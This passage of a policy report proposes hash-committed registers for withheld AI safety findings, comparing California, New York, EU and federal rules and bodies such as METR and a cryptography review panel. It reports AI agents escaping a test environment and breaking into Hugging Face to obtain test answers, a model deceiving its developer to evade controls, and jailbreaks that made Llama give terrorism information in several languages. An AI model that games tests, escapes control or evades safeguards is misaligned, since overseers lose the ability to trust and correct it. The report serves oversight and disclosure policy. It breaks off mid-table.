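The incident rules cover things that have already gone wrong, and even some serious failures may not qualify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the incident.

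California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the developer was not testing for that behaviour and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the higher risk would be the hardest requirement to meet in the Hugging Face case.

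A withheld finding usually involves no harm at all, so it is not an incident. It could still reach California in a risk summary if it concerns a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things in that event:

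- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical finding that model M outperformed experts at spotting errors in dangerous laboratory work might qualify. But the quarterly summaries cover only risks from internal use, and a developer could argue that its own staff's use of M endangers nobody. It would then not have to report anything about M to California until it released the model.

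The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in encryption probably fall outside the definition, because people could use the mathematics in an attack without an AI model. The EU's model reports would not have covered the weaknesses yet either, because the companies found them with unreleased models. If this reading is right, the companies could legally have kept the discovery from all of these regulators.

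One answer is to make developers report what their models can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A bill introduced in the US House in June would do this, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would be hard to enforce fairly because, as Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, there are no agreed methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Two honest developers could test equally dangerous models in different ways, and only one might find something to report.

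### How two regulators measure up

California and the EU differ most in their power to check what they receive:

| A registrar must | California, under SB 53 | The EU, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Short reports and summaries | Detailed model reports and incident reports |
| Date | It knows when a report arrived but need not publish the date | The same |
| Store securely | It must protect internal-use reports and limit access to them | It must have effective cybersecurity and delete data it no longer needs |
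| Keep confidential | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Article 78 protects trade secrets and security interests |
| Check | SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand the evidence | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| Compel | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
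| Publish | Anonymous totals for incidents | A list of the most capable models, but not of findings |

California's fines are too small to deter a large company. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a false claim earned a developer $10 million, as in the earlier example, a single $1 million fine would leave it $9 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

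The EU's weak point is storage, because Article 78 requires authorities to delete information once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This is sensible for trade secrets, but an official might reasonably delete a model report when the model goes off the market, several years before the sealed finding in it is safe to publish. The AI Office should therefore not hold the only escrow copy unless the law recognizes a later reveal as a purpose for keeping it.

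SB 53 already comes close to creating commitments. When a developer redacts part of a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But outsiders can't check that the text it later produces is the text it originally removed. The developer could solve this by publishing a hash of the full document, made with a nonce, alongside the redacted version.

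### A report is not a register entry

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer tells California in confidence that one of its models poses little biological risk. Two years later, somebody uses the model in an attack, and the company says it had warned the state. The public cannot get the report through a records request. Officials could contradict the company, but they may stay silent if the report contained a hint of danger that they overlooked. Outsiders have only the company's word unless one side releases the document, and if one does, they still have to trust that it is the original.

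The two-year-old report would be far more useful if the state had published its hash when it arrived. That requires only a small change to the procedure:

1. The developer sends the regulator its report, a nonce and the resulting hash.
2. The regulator recomputes the hash to make sure that it matches. This takes less than a second and no expertise.
3. The regulator publishes the hash, the date it arrived and a date for deciding whether to open the report.
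4. When the reason for secrecy has passed, the regulator or the developer publishes the report and the nonce.

The public entry could be a single line. This one is invented:

```
Entry      Received      Hash           Next review   Status
2027-014   31 Mar 2027   6e1b...c94d    31 Mar 2029   sealed
```

The entry would prevent both the company and the state from changing their accounts later, but it would not show that the report was true. The state should put its entries in an append-only log with outside witnesses.

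California's quarterly timetable would work much like fixed-interval commitments, in which a new hash does not reveal a new finding. SB 53 would need one change, because it requires a summary only of "any assessment" the developer has made. A developer that has made none should have to file a page stating that, and the state should publish that page's hash with the others. With ten large developers, the state would publish 40 hashes a year.

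Incident reports are harder to disguise because they arrive at irregular times. The regulator could batch them with the developer's next quarterly filing and privately issue a signed receipt for each one, so that the developer could still prove the exact date.

Most reports also contain too little to be worth sealing alone. Arnold and Llerena criticize the existing laws for requiring little more than a date and a brief summary. A hash of that summary would commit the developer only to what the summary says, so the report should quote the root hash of the developer's full sealed file. The regulator would not need to hold the file, but if it later demanded the evidence, the developer could not substitute a more flattering version.

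A developer can do this without a new law by publishing a hash of its confidential report on its website and asking the regulator to confirm that the hash matches the report. New York may be the easiest place to start with a rule that binds all developers, because its new office has the power to issue regulations. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53, which gives the state's emergency office no general power to add duties.

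### What the federal proposals would add

Congress is considering three proposals on advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Two representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, led the original bill, which went to House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, so some of the details may have changed. The July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close several gaps in the state laws:

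- The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report it.
- Catastrophic risks would include a model's help in developing a *cyber* weapon, if that help is not publicly available. This might cover an attack on encryption.
- Whenever a developer blacked out part of a required publication, the regulator would receive the full text.
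- Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months and could see unredacted records.

A violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million for each day it continues, so at the maximum rate a false claim worth $10 million would stop being profitable on the eleventh day. The public would still learn very little about individual findings. The regulator would publish a list of large developers, and send Congress and the president anonymous information about incidents once a year from 2028. But it could set the format of developers' reports, so it could require a hash without new legislation.

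The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This would give a registrar unusual leverage, because it could withhold approval until the developer had sealed the evidence from its tests. A developer that never plans to release its model would not face this pressure, and some of the most dangerous findings may come from such models.

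**The SAFE AI Act** would go furthest in checking developers' claims. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies could use them, even internally, so they could confirm on the day a developer sealed a file that it matched what they had seen. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but note that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they published an outline in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so there may still be time to add a public register.

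Any of these regulators would need money and staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, had an annual budget of $15 million in June, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). An earlier proposal by Trahan and Obernolte would have raised it to $100 million. Publishing hashes costs almost nothing, but $15 million would not pay for many specialists who can judge a new attack on encryption or a biology experiment.

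### A store that everyone wants to rob

The most serious objection to a government registrar is that it would attract spies, because it would hold every developer's most dangerous findings. Regulators have failed to protect secrets before. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and read companies' announcements before the public could.

A central store raises the risk that any one developer's files are stolen, and also the risk that every developer's files are stolen at once. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5% chance of having its files stolen in a given year, and the central store has a 3% chance. Adding the store raises the risk to any one developer's files from 5% to about 8%, but it raises the chance that a thief gets all ten developers' files in the same year from almost nothing to 3%.

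The regulator can avoid this by leaving the evidence where it is. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read sensitive records on company premises, without copying anything or taking notes. A regulator could accept similar terms for sealed files and take away only the hash and a short verdict. Independent custodians would still have to hold the escrow copy.

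Each additional reader also raises the risk of a leak. California can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, though it has to "strongly consider" the risks first. Under the FRONTIER Act, every state's attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports. If all 50 did so, and each office had an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Most of these offices need to know only that a report exists and whether the developer filed it on time, which they could learn from the public register.

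There are also good reasons to share reports more widely. Arnold and Llerena find it odd that some state laws restrict what states can pass on about companies' internal use of AI, since the federal government is better able to handle a threat to national security. A report has drawbacks but no benefit if nobody competent reads it. The best compromise is to send the claim statement to the few agencies that can act on it and keep the method out of the report.

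Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they supervise. New York's office will charge developers fees to fund its work, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Compulsory fees are less worrying than voluntary ones because a developer cannot withhold them in response to an awkward question, but a regulator may still come to see the industry's success as its own. Outside witnesses would prevent a friendly regulator from secretly changing dates or removing an embarrassing entry, though it could still neglect to ask for evidence.

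### Lawsuits and rival governments

A developer's lawyers may reasonably object that anything it files could end up in court. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but does not protect them from a demand for documents in a lawsuit. The victim of an attack could ask a judge for a report showing that the developer knew of the danger. California's law of evidence lets a public agency resist handing over information it received in confidence, but the judge has to weigh the need for secrecy against the needs of the case.

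Filing adds less legal risk than it seems to, because the victim could demand the same documents from the developer directly. Courts can also allow only the lawyers and their experts to see the documents. A register mainly proves that a document existed on a certain date. This benefits the public because it makes it harder for a developer to claim that it knew nothing.

But fear of lawsuits could lead a developer to write vaguer reports or avoid running a test. Arnold and Llerena warn of this incentive when a law requires companies to report their assessments without setting minimum standards for them. A developer that looks less carefully has less to report. The remedy is to require certain tests and treat a missing result as a violation.

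Several governments may want the same finding. A company that sells its model in California, New York and the EU already has three sets of deadlines, and a federal law would add another. California and New York can accept compliance with suitable federal incident rules in place of their own, which would reduce the paperwork. Under Article 78, the EU can share confidential information with countries that have signed an agreement to protect it.

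Differences over secrecy are harder to settle. The US government could use export controls or a secrecy order to stop an American company from sending a method to the EU. The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers remove material from a model report if national security law requires it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A state could therefore have no right to see the report it most wanted.

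A shared hash would limit the confusion. If the developer quotes the same root in every filing, each government can check that its documents come from the same sealed file, even if some governments have received fewer parts than others. The hash contains no technical information, so there is little reason to forbid its export. If a company told California that its model was harmless and told Washington that it was dangerous, it would have to explain why it made conflicting claim statements under one root, or why it used two different roots.

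### Keeping only the hashes

A government could avoid many of these problems by collecting only hashes. Spies who broke in would find nothing that wasn't already public. Officials would have no findings to leak, and a court would have to get the underlying file from the developer. Even a small agency could run such a register.

It would also leave officials unable to check the files. They would know no more than the readers who saw Anthropic's 15 hashes in April, and the files could be empty. Official registration might even make an empty file look more credible than posting its hash on the company's own website would, so the register should carry a clear notice that nobody has examined the contents.

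A better arrangement is to collect only hashes but keep the right to inspect any file without warning. If a regulator picked one filing in ten at random and read it at the developer's offices, a developer that filed an empty document every quarter would have a 34% chance of being caught within a year and an 88% chance within five. The AI Office could probably do this for the most capable models under its existing power to demand documents. California's emergency office would first need the legislature to give it a right to see the evidence.

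## Safety institutes, evaluators and expert panels as registrars

California's emergency office has no right to see the evidence behind the reports it receives. Developers already show such evidence voluntarily to some bodies that have no legal power over them. Government institutes test models before release, staff from a nonprofit spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, and a group of cryptographers read one of the company's attacks two weeks before the public did. These people can judge a finding better than most officials. But a developer can withdraw their access, and it often has a say in what they publish.

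### Dating, confirming and vouching

An outside body could do three different jobs for a developer with a withheld finding:

| Service | What the body has to do | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dating | Record the hash and the day it arrived | The file existed by that day |
| Confirming | Read the evidence or repeat the test | A competent outsider believes the claim |
| Vouching | Weigh the danger of publishing against the benefit | An outsider agrees that the finding should stay secret |

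A registrar needs no specialist expertise to date a finding, but does need it to confirm that the finding is correct. Vouching for the developer's decision to withhold the finding takes a different kind of knowledge. A mathematician may be certain that an attack works but not know how long banks need to replace the system it breaks. An evaluator may also confirm a finding and still think that the developer ought to publish it.

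A registrar can offer one service without the others, as long as the register makes clear which. Otherwise readers will mistake a date for an endorsement. An invented entry might look like this:

```
Entry 2027-031
Dated       4 May 2027, registrar A
Confirmed   19 June 2027, panel B (read the proof, did not run the attack)
Vouched     not requested
```

The last line prevents the developer from claiming later that panel B approved of its secrecy.

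### Institutes that test models by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes some of its results. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office dated 3 December, says that the institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tests the most capable models before release. The institute could therefore confirm many capability findings with little extra work. The developer would submit the root hash of its sealed file along with the model, and the institute would run its own tests and quote the hash in a signed statement of the results.

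The developer decides which models the institute sees, though. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September, and people in Britain worried that only Washington would review such models in future. Relations seem to have survived, but a registrar that relies on voluntary submissions may lack evidence about the model that readers are worried about. The register should at least list the models that a developer refused to submit.

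The American counterpart has had three names. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, and planned to give them feedback together with the British institute, according to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before release. The centre also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST's page of the same name describes as the industry's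 main point of contact in the US government, working through voluntary agreements.

CAISSI is poorly placed to keep a public register. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has staff who report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), two versions of one Associated Press story from November. An administration might want to delay an alarming result until after an election, or to release one about a company it dislikes. The White House has also been secretive about its own rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August and had not published it by 10 September.

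Six companies have since made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That could bring more outsiders into the companies, but a company can abandon a voluntary pledge when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

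### A government study that never came out

A public body can withhold a finding even when no developer asks it to. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but NIST never published the report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

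People familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that NIST held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials needed no order, only a guess at what their next bosses would dislike. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. These sources are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. One participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility towards diversity programmes, while another theory is that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction.

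Representatives of the companies attended, so those companies could start fixing the problems, but everyone else lost out. For example, the researchers got Meta's Llama model to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other developers could have tested their own models in the same languages.

A hash with a review date would have shown the public that a report existed and was overdue, but it would not have got the report published. That would have required someone outside the government to have a copy and the right to publish it after the deadline. Humane Intelligence might have been a natural choice, although a company that hopes for more government work has a reason to keep quiet.

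### The clearing-house proposal

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a permanent place for developers to report dangerous findings. A *dual-use* capability is one that can serve both attackers and defenders. The proposal centres on an information clearing house that connects developers, US agencies and other companies. A companion memo, which IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* summarises, fills in who would do what:

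1. Congress requires developers of advanced models to report the results of their dual-use evaluations to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department.
2. The bureau sorts the reports by urgency and passes them to people who can act.
3. For each type of threat, a designated agency leads a working group of officials, companies and civil society organisations, which plans the defence.

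The Federation of American Scientists memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* bases its proposal partly on how security researchers report software flaws. It warns that without clear responsibility for each threat, defenders will have too little time to prepare.

Congress has not created the clearing house. The voluntary testing agreements serve some of its functions, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported the encryption weaknesses they had found to the government without it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a similar body for flaws in AI systems, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard reports to everyone affected. The gap is largest in biology. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, written after Mythos Preview appeared, observes that government and industry have no established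 way of sharing information about biological risks from AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now looks like an awkward choice to receive developers' reports, because it administers export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. A developer may report a dangerous capability late or vaguely if the bureau could use the report as evidence to block its sales. But an office without any power might receive no reports at all. Developers could instead file with a body such as CAISI, which would show the bureau a report only when it judged the danger to be urgent.

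O'Brien and colleagues designed the clearing house to warn people who can act, rather than to prove anything to the public later. It could do both by publishing a quarterly batch of hashes of the reports it receives.

### How METR reviewed evidence it could not publish

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gone furthest in telling readers about evidence they cannot see. It has worked under several sets of terms in 2026.

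In March, METR read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version, then gives METR's assessment. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a February report, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on private evidence and that METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

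METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR test their most capable internal models. METR explained when it released the results that the companies could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

Anthropic had much more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR on 20 October. Anthropic could have cut any passage or stopped publication. It cut nothing, and METR printed these terms at the top of the review. Without that note, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had cut anything.

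The most ambitious review, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

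Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

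As a result, readers can check only the weaker part of the case. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic has been progressing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), but METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The hidden evidence may justify the higher figure, but METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

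Most of what Anthropic removed was probably closer to a trade secret than to a withheld finding. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but any company would want to keep such information from its rivals.

Reading the private evidence also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote internally with what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated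 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

A registrar could turn METR's practice into a standard procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree in writing on what the developer may remove and what the evaluator may say about the gaps.
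2. The evaluator reads everything and writes a full report.
3. The developer marks what it wants to remove. It cannot change the conclusions.
4. The evaluator publishes the rest with a list of the gaps. For each one, it describes the type of evidence, how far the conclusions depend on it, and whether it agrees that the evidence should stay secret.
5. Both sides sign the full report and publish its hash, made with a nonce.

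With a published hash, anyone who later received the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic could check that it was the report METR had signed in November. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version on 27 November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its reply, by White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to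 subpoena the company.

One weakness of METR as a registrar is that it needs the companies' goodwill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and METR took no payment for the November review. But METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, and it lists five companies that have given it such access. The access probably matters more than the money it saves, because METR could not do such a review without it.

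The other weakness is security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. But it now knows the secrets of several leading developers, and better-equipped attackers are likely to try to steal them.

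### A panel of cryptographers

In late November, a new organisation called the Cryptography Incident Review Group listed 21 cryptographers from universities and companies on its website. They serve in a personal capacity and offer advice on how to disclose a break in encryption. Anthropic had sent several of them its results on lattice cryptography on 16 November, and the group published its verdict on 30 November.

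Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and it is the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had found a quantum attack on some of these problems whose running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. That sounds like a disaster for the standards. But an attack can grow slowly and still start from an enormous number. In this invented example, the old attack takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps and the new one takes n<sup>20 × log₂ n</sup>:

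| Size of the problem (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> steps | 2<sup>1,280</sup> steps |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> steps | 2<sup>2,880</sup> steps |

The new attack is better only for large n, but the standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more blocks of that size. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the real attack would need far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. The group expects improvements soon and recommends that people keep adopting the standards, at the highest security level they can manage.

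A registrar without specialists could have dated this result, but confirming it might well have alarmed people. The panel took two weeks to confirm what the attack does and explain its limits. It used AI models to help estimate the cost, so even a small panel may be able to keep up with a steady flow of findings.

Expertise of this kind comes with conflicts of interest. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards the group was defending. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave few people who understand the subject. Because Anthropic published the results, other cryptographers can check the group's reasoning, but they could not do so for a finding that stayed sealed. A panel reviewing a sealed finding should include people who have built their careers on attacking such systems, and each member should sign separately.

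Setting up a panel in a hurry also hints that there is a finding to review. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, publicised the group while rumours about broken encryption were spreading, then had to explain that it was independent and that he had not meant his post as a hint. Otto also noted that the group's website did not specify how it chose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. A permanent panel with published rules would attract less attention when it started work.

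The group also asked developers to report their failures, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. For example, Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and the group counts that as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure.

But listing every failed attack can reveal which one succeeded. If a developer attacks ten systems and reports that nine resisted, readers will suspect the tenth is vulnerable. To avoid this, the developer could seal its full list of targets before it starts and the results when it finishes, then publish both once people have replaced the vulnerable system. In the meantime, it could privately tell the panel which systems resisted.

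### How the bodies compare

| | Expertise | Independence | Security | Continuity | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models | A government body that needs developers' consent | Probably strong | State funding, but ministers can change its role | Publishes some results |
| CAISSI | Testing models | Staff report informally to the White House | Probably strong | Third name, no permanent leader | Has stopped publishing research |
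| METR | Testing models and judging developers' arguments | No payment for its November review, but needs access | Two near misses in 2026 | A nonprofit that could run short of money | Can state its conclusions, but the developer can redact evidence |
| Cryptography Incident Review Group | Cryptography only | Personal capacity, but some members have a stake in the systems | Depends on each member's precautions | Members have other jobs | Published its own verdict, with no stated rules |

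None of these bodies should hold the only escrow copy, which may have to last for decades. The British institute is probably the best of the four at dating and confirming findings about models, but the panel is clearly better at confirming findings about encryption. None of the four is an obvious choice to vouch that secrecy is justified, because the institutes answer to governments that may want to use a finding, and METR and the panel may know too little about how quickly defenders can act.

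### One registrar or several

Several registrars are better than one for proving when a file existed. They handle only hashes, so an extra registrar cannot leak anything from the file. If each has a 10% chance of losing or hiding an entry, the chance that three independent registrars all do so is 0.1%. But a developer could seal one prediction with a registrar in London and the opposite prediction with one in Washington. Registrars can prevent this by copying every entry into one shared list.

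Confirming a finding requires seeing the secret, and anyone who sees it could leak it, so one or two specialist bodies per finding are probably enough.

A developer that wants an evaluator to vouch for keeping a finding secret may ask one after another until somebody agrees. If each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing, the developer has a 67% chance of getting an endorsement it does not deserve. The registrar should therefore choose the evaluator, or at least record each request before the evaluator starts reading. If the first evaluator refuses and the second agrees, the registrar should show both answers beside the entry.

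## A complete protocol, and whether each party would follow it

Nobody yet runs a complete commit-and-reveal protocol for withheld findings. The one below is this report's own proposal, and its time limits are rough guesses. It needs two registrars in different countries, five custodians with no more than two in any country, and a panel of expert readers whom the registrars choose.

1. **Prepare the file.** The developer has 14 days from the day it decides to withhold a finding. The file has a standard layout, with a single claim statement in the first part. It includes a vaguer version of the claim that would be safe to publish, and a signed explanation of why the rest would not be.
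2. **Hash it.** The developer gives each part a nonce, combines the parts in a Merkle tree using SHA-3-512, and takes the root as its commitment.
3. **Lodge it.** The developer sends the root to both registrars, which give it the next serial number in a single sequence for that developer.
4. **Collect receipts.** Each registrar signs a receipt with the number, the root and the time. Every Monday it adds one hash covering that week's receipts to its public append-only log, even if there were none.
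5. **Deposit the escrow copy.** The custodians receive the encrypted file and one share each of the key. Any three shares will open it. The custodians check that the file matches the root.
6. **Publish the entry.** The registrars list the root, the next review date and the status, or hold the entry back if even this would help attackers. They keep serial numbers private until January, because a gap in the sequence would reveal a missing entry. Then they publish every number that each developer used in the previous year, with its status.
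7. **Review.** Within 60 days, the readers report whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the file should stay closed. They reconsider the secrecy at every review date.
8. **Check the triggers.** Anyone can tell the registrars that a trigger has occurred. The readers have 14 days to decide whether it has, or one day if people are in danger.
9. **Open.** The developer shows the relevant parts to the people entitled to see them.
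10. **Verify.** Those people recompute the root, compare it with the receipts and the log, and judge the evidence.
11. **Record a default.** If the developer misses a date, the registrars mark the entry overdue and the custodians open the escrow copy for the readers.

The developer has to account for every serial number. For each one, the register must eventually show that the developer opened the file, that the readers confirmed or rejected the claim, or that the developer withdrew the file for a reason the readers accepted.

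*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes something similar for safety research. A committee signs a form stating who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would help, how much to release and when to reconsider. A public log names the members who signed. Anyone who objects can get a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision. The log entry does not include a hash of the withheld material, though Navaie's wider code calls for lists of file hashes. The form, the named signatories and the right of appeal would fit easily into steps 1 and 7.

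### Two invented findings

Suppose Alder and Birch are AI developers. Alder asks 80 people with no laboratory experience to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous biological task. Half of them get help from an unreleased model, and 24 of those 40 succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without it. The success rates differ by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 60.

Birch discovers a technique that makes 9 of 11 AI models answer most of 200 requests they would normally refuse. Six companies make the 11 models. Anyone can download 3 of the 9 models the technique works on.

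| | Alder's biology result | Birch's way past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the file | Test protocol, task, every participant's result, grading, dissent | The technique, all the answers, the same requests without the technique, the two models that resisted |
| Identity of the model | Weight hash, with the encrypted weights kept for two years | Names, versions and test dates, plus weight hashes for the downloadable models |
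| Public entry | Nothing until January | A line at once, with the subject added after 30 days |
| Who may read the file now | The readers, a health agency and a government testing institute | The readers and the six companies |
| Who may publish | The readers may release the vaguer claim, but nobody may publish the task | Birch may publish a general explanation after 90 days |
| Who may delay publication | The readers, for up to two years at a time | The readers, once, for 30 days |
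| Triggers | Alder cites the result in public, a downloadable model matches it, or investigators suspect a link to an attack | The 90 days pass, someone else publishes the technique, or attackers start using it |

The public entry for Birch's finding would look like this on the first day:

```
Root          Received     Next review   Status   Subject
9d04...a7e2   3 May 2027   1 Aug 2027    sealed   due 2 June
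```

This line reveals little, because everyone already assumes that people can get past AI models' safeguards. The subject reveals more, so the registrars first give the companies a month to repair the models that run on their own servers. Announcing Alder's result would show thieves which company's model to steal.

More people need to read Birch's file immediately than Alder's. The six companies cannot repair their models without knowing the technique in Birch's file, but each could leak it. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so within 90 days, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. Alder's file can stay with a handful of experts because no outside company has anything to repair.

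The readers also have to check the two claims differently. They can try Birch's technique in an afternoon, but they should do so in the first week, before the companies change their models. They can test it fairly on the downloadable models at any time. Repeating Alder's trial would take months and 80 new participants, so the readers will mostly have to rely on its records. If Alder had decided beforehand that a gain of 25 points would count as "serious" help, the readers might confirm that the model helped but not that the help was serious, because the interval starts at 20.

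Birch's exact prompts should stay sealed after the general explanation comes out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and showing the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Published prompts can make misuse easier and weaken later tests, and nobody can recall the three downloadable models.

### When somebody cheats

| Misbehaviour | What catches it | What can still go wrong |
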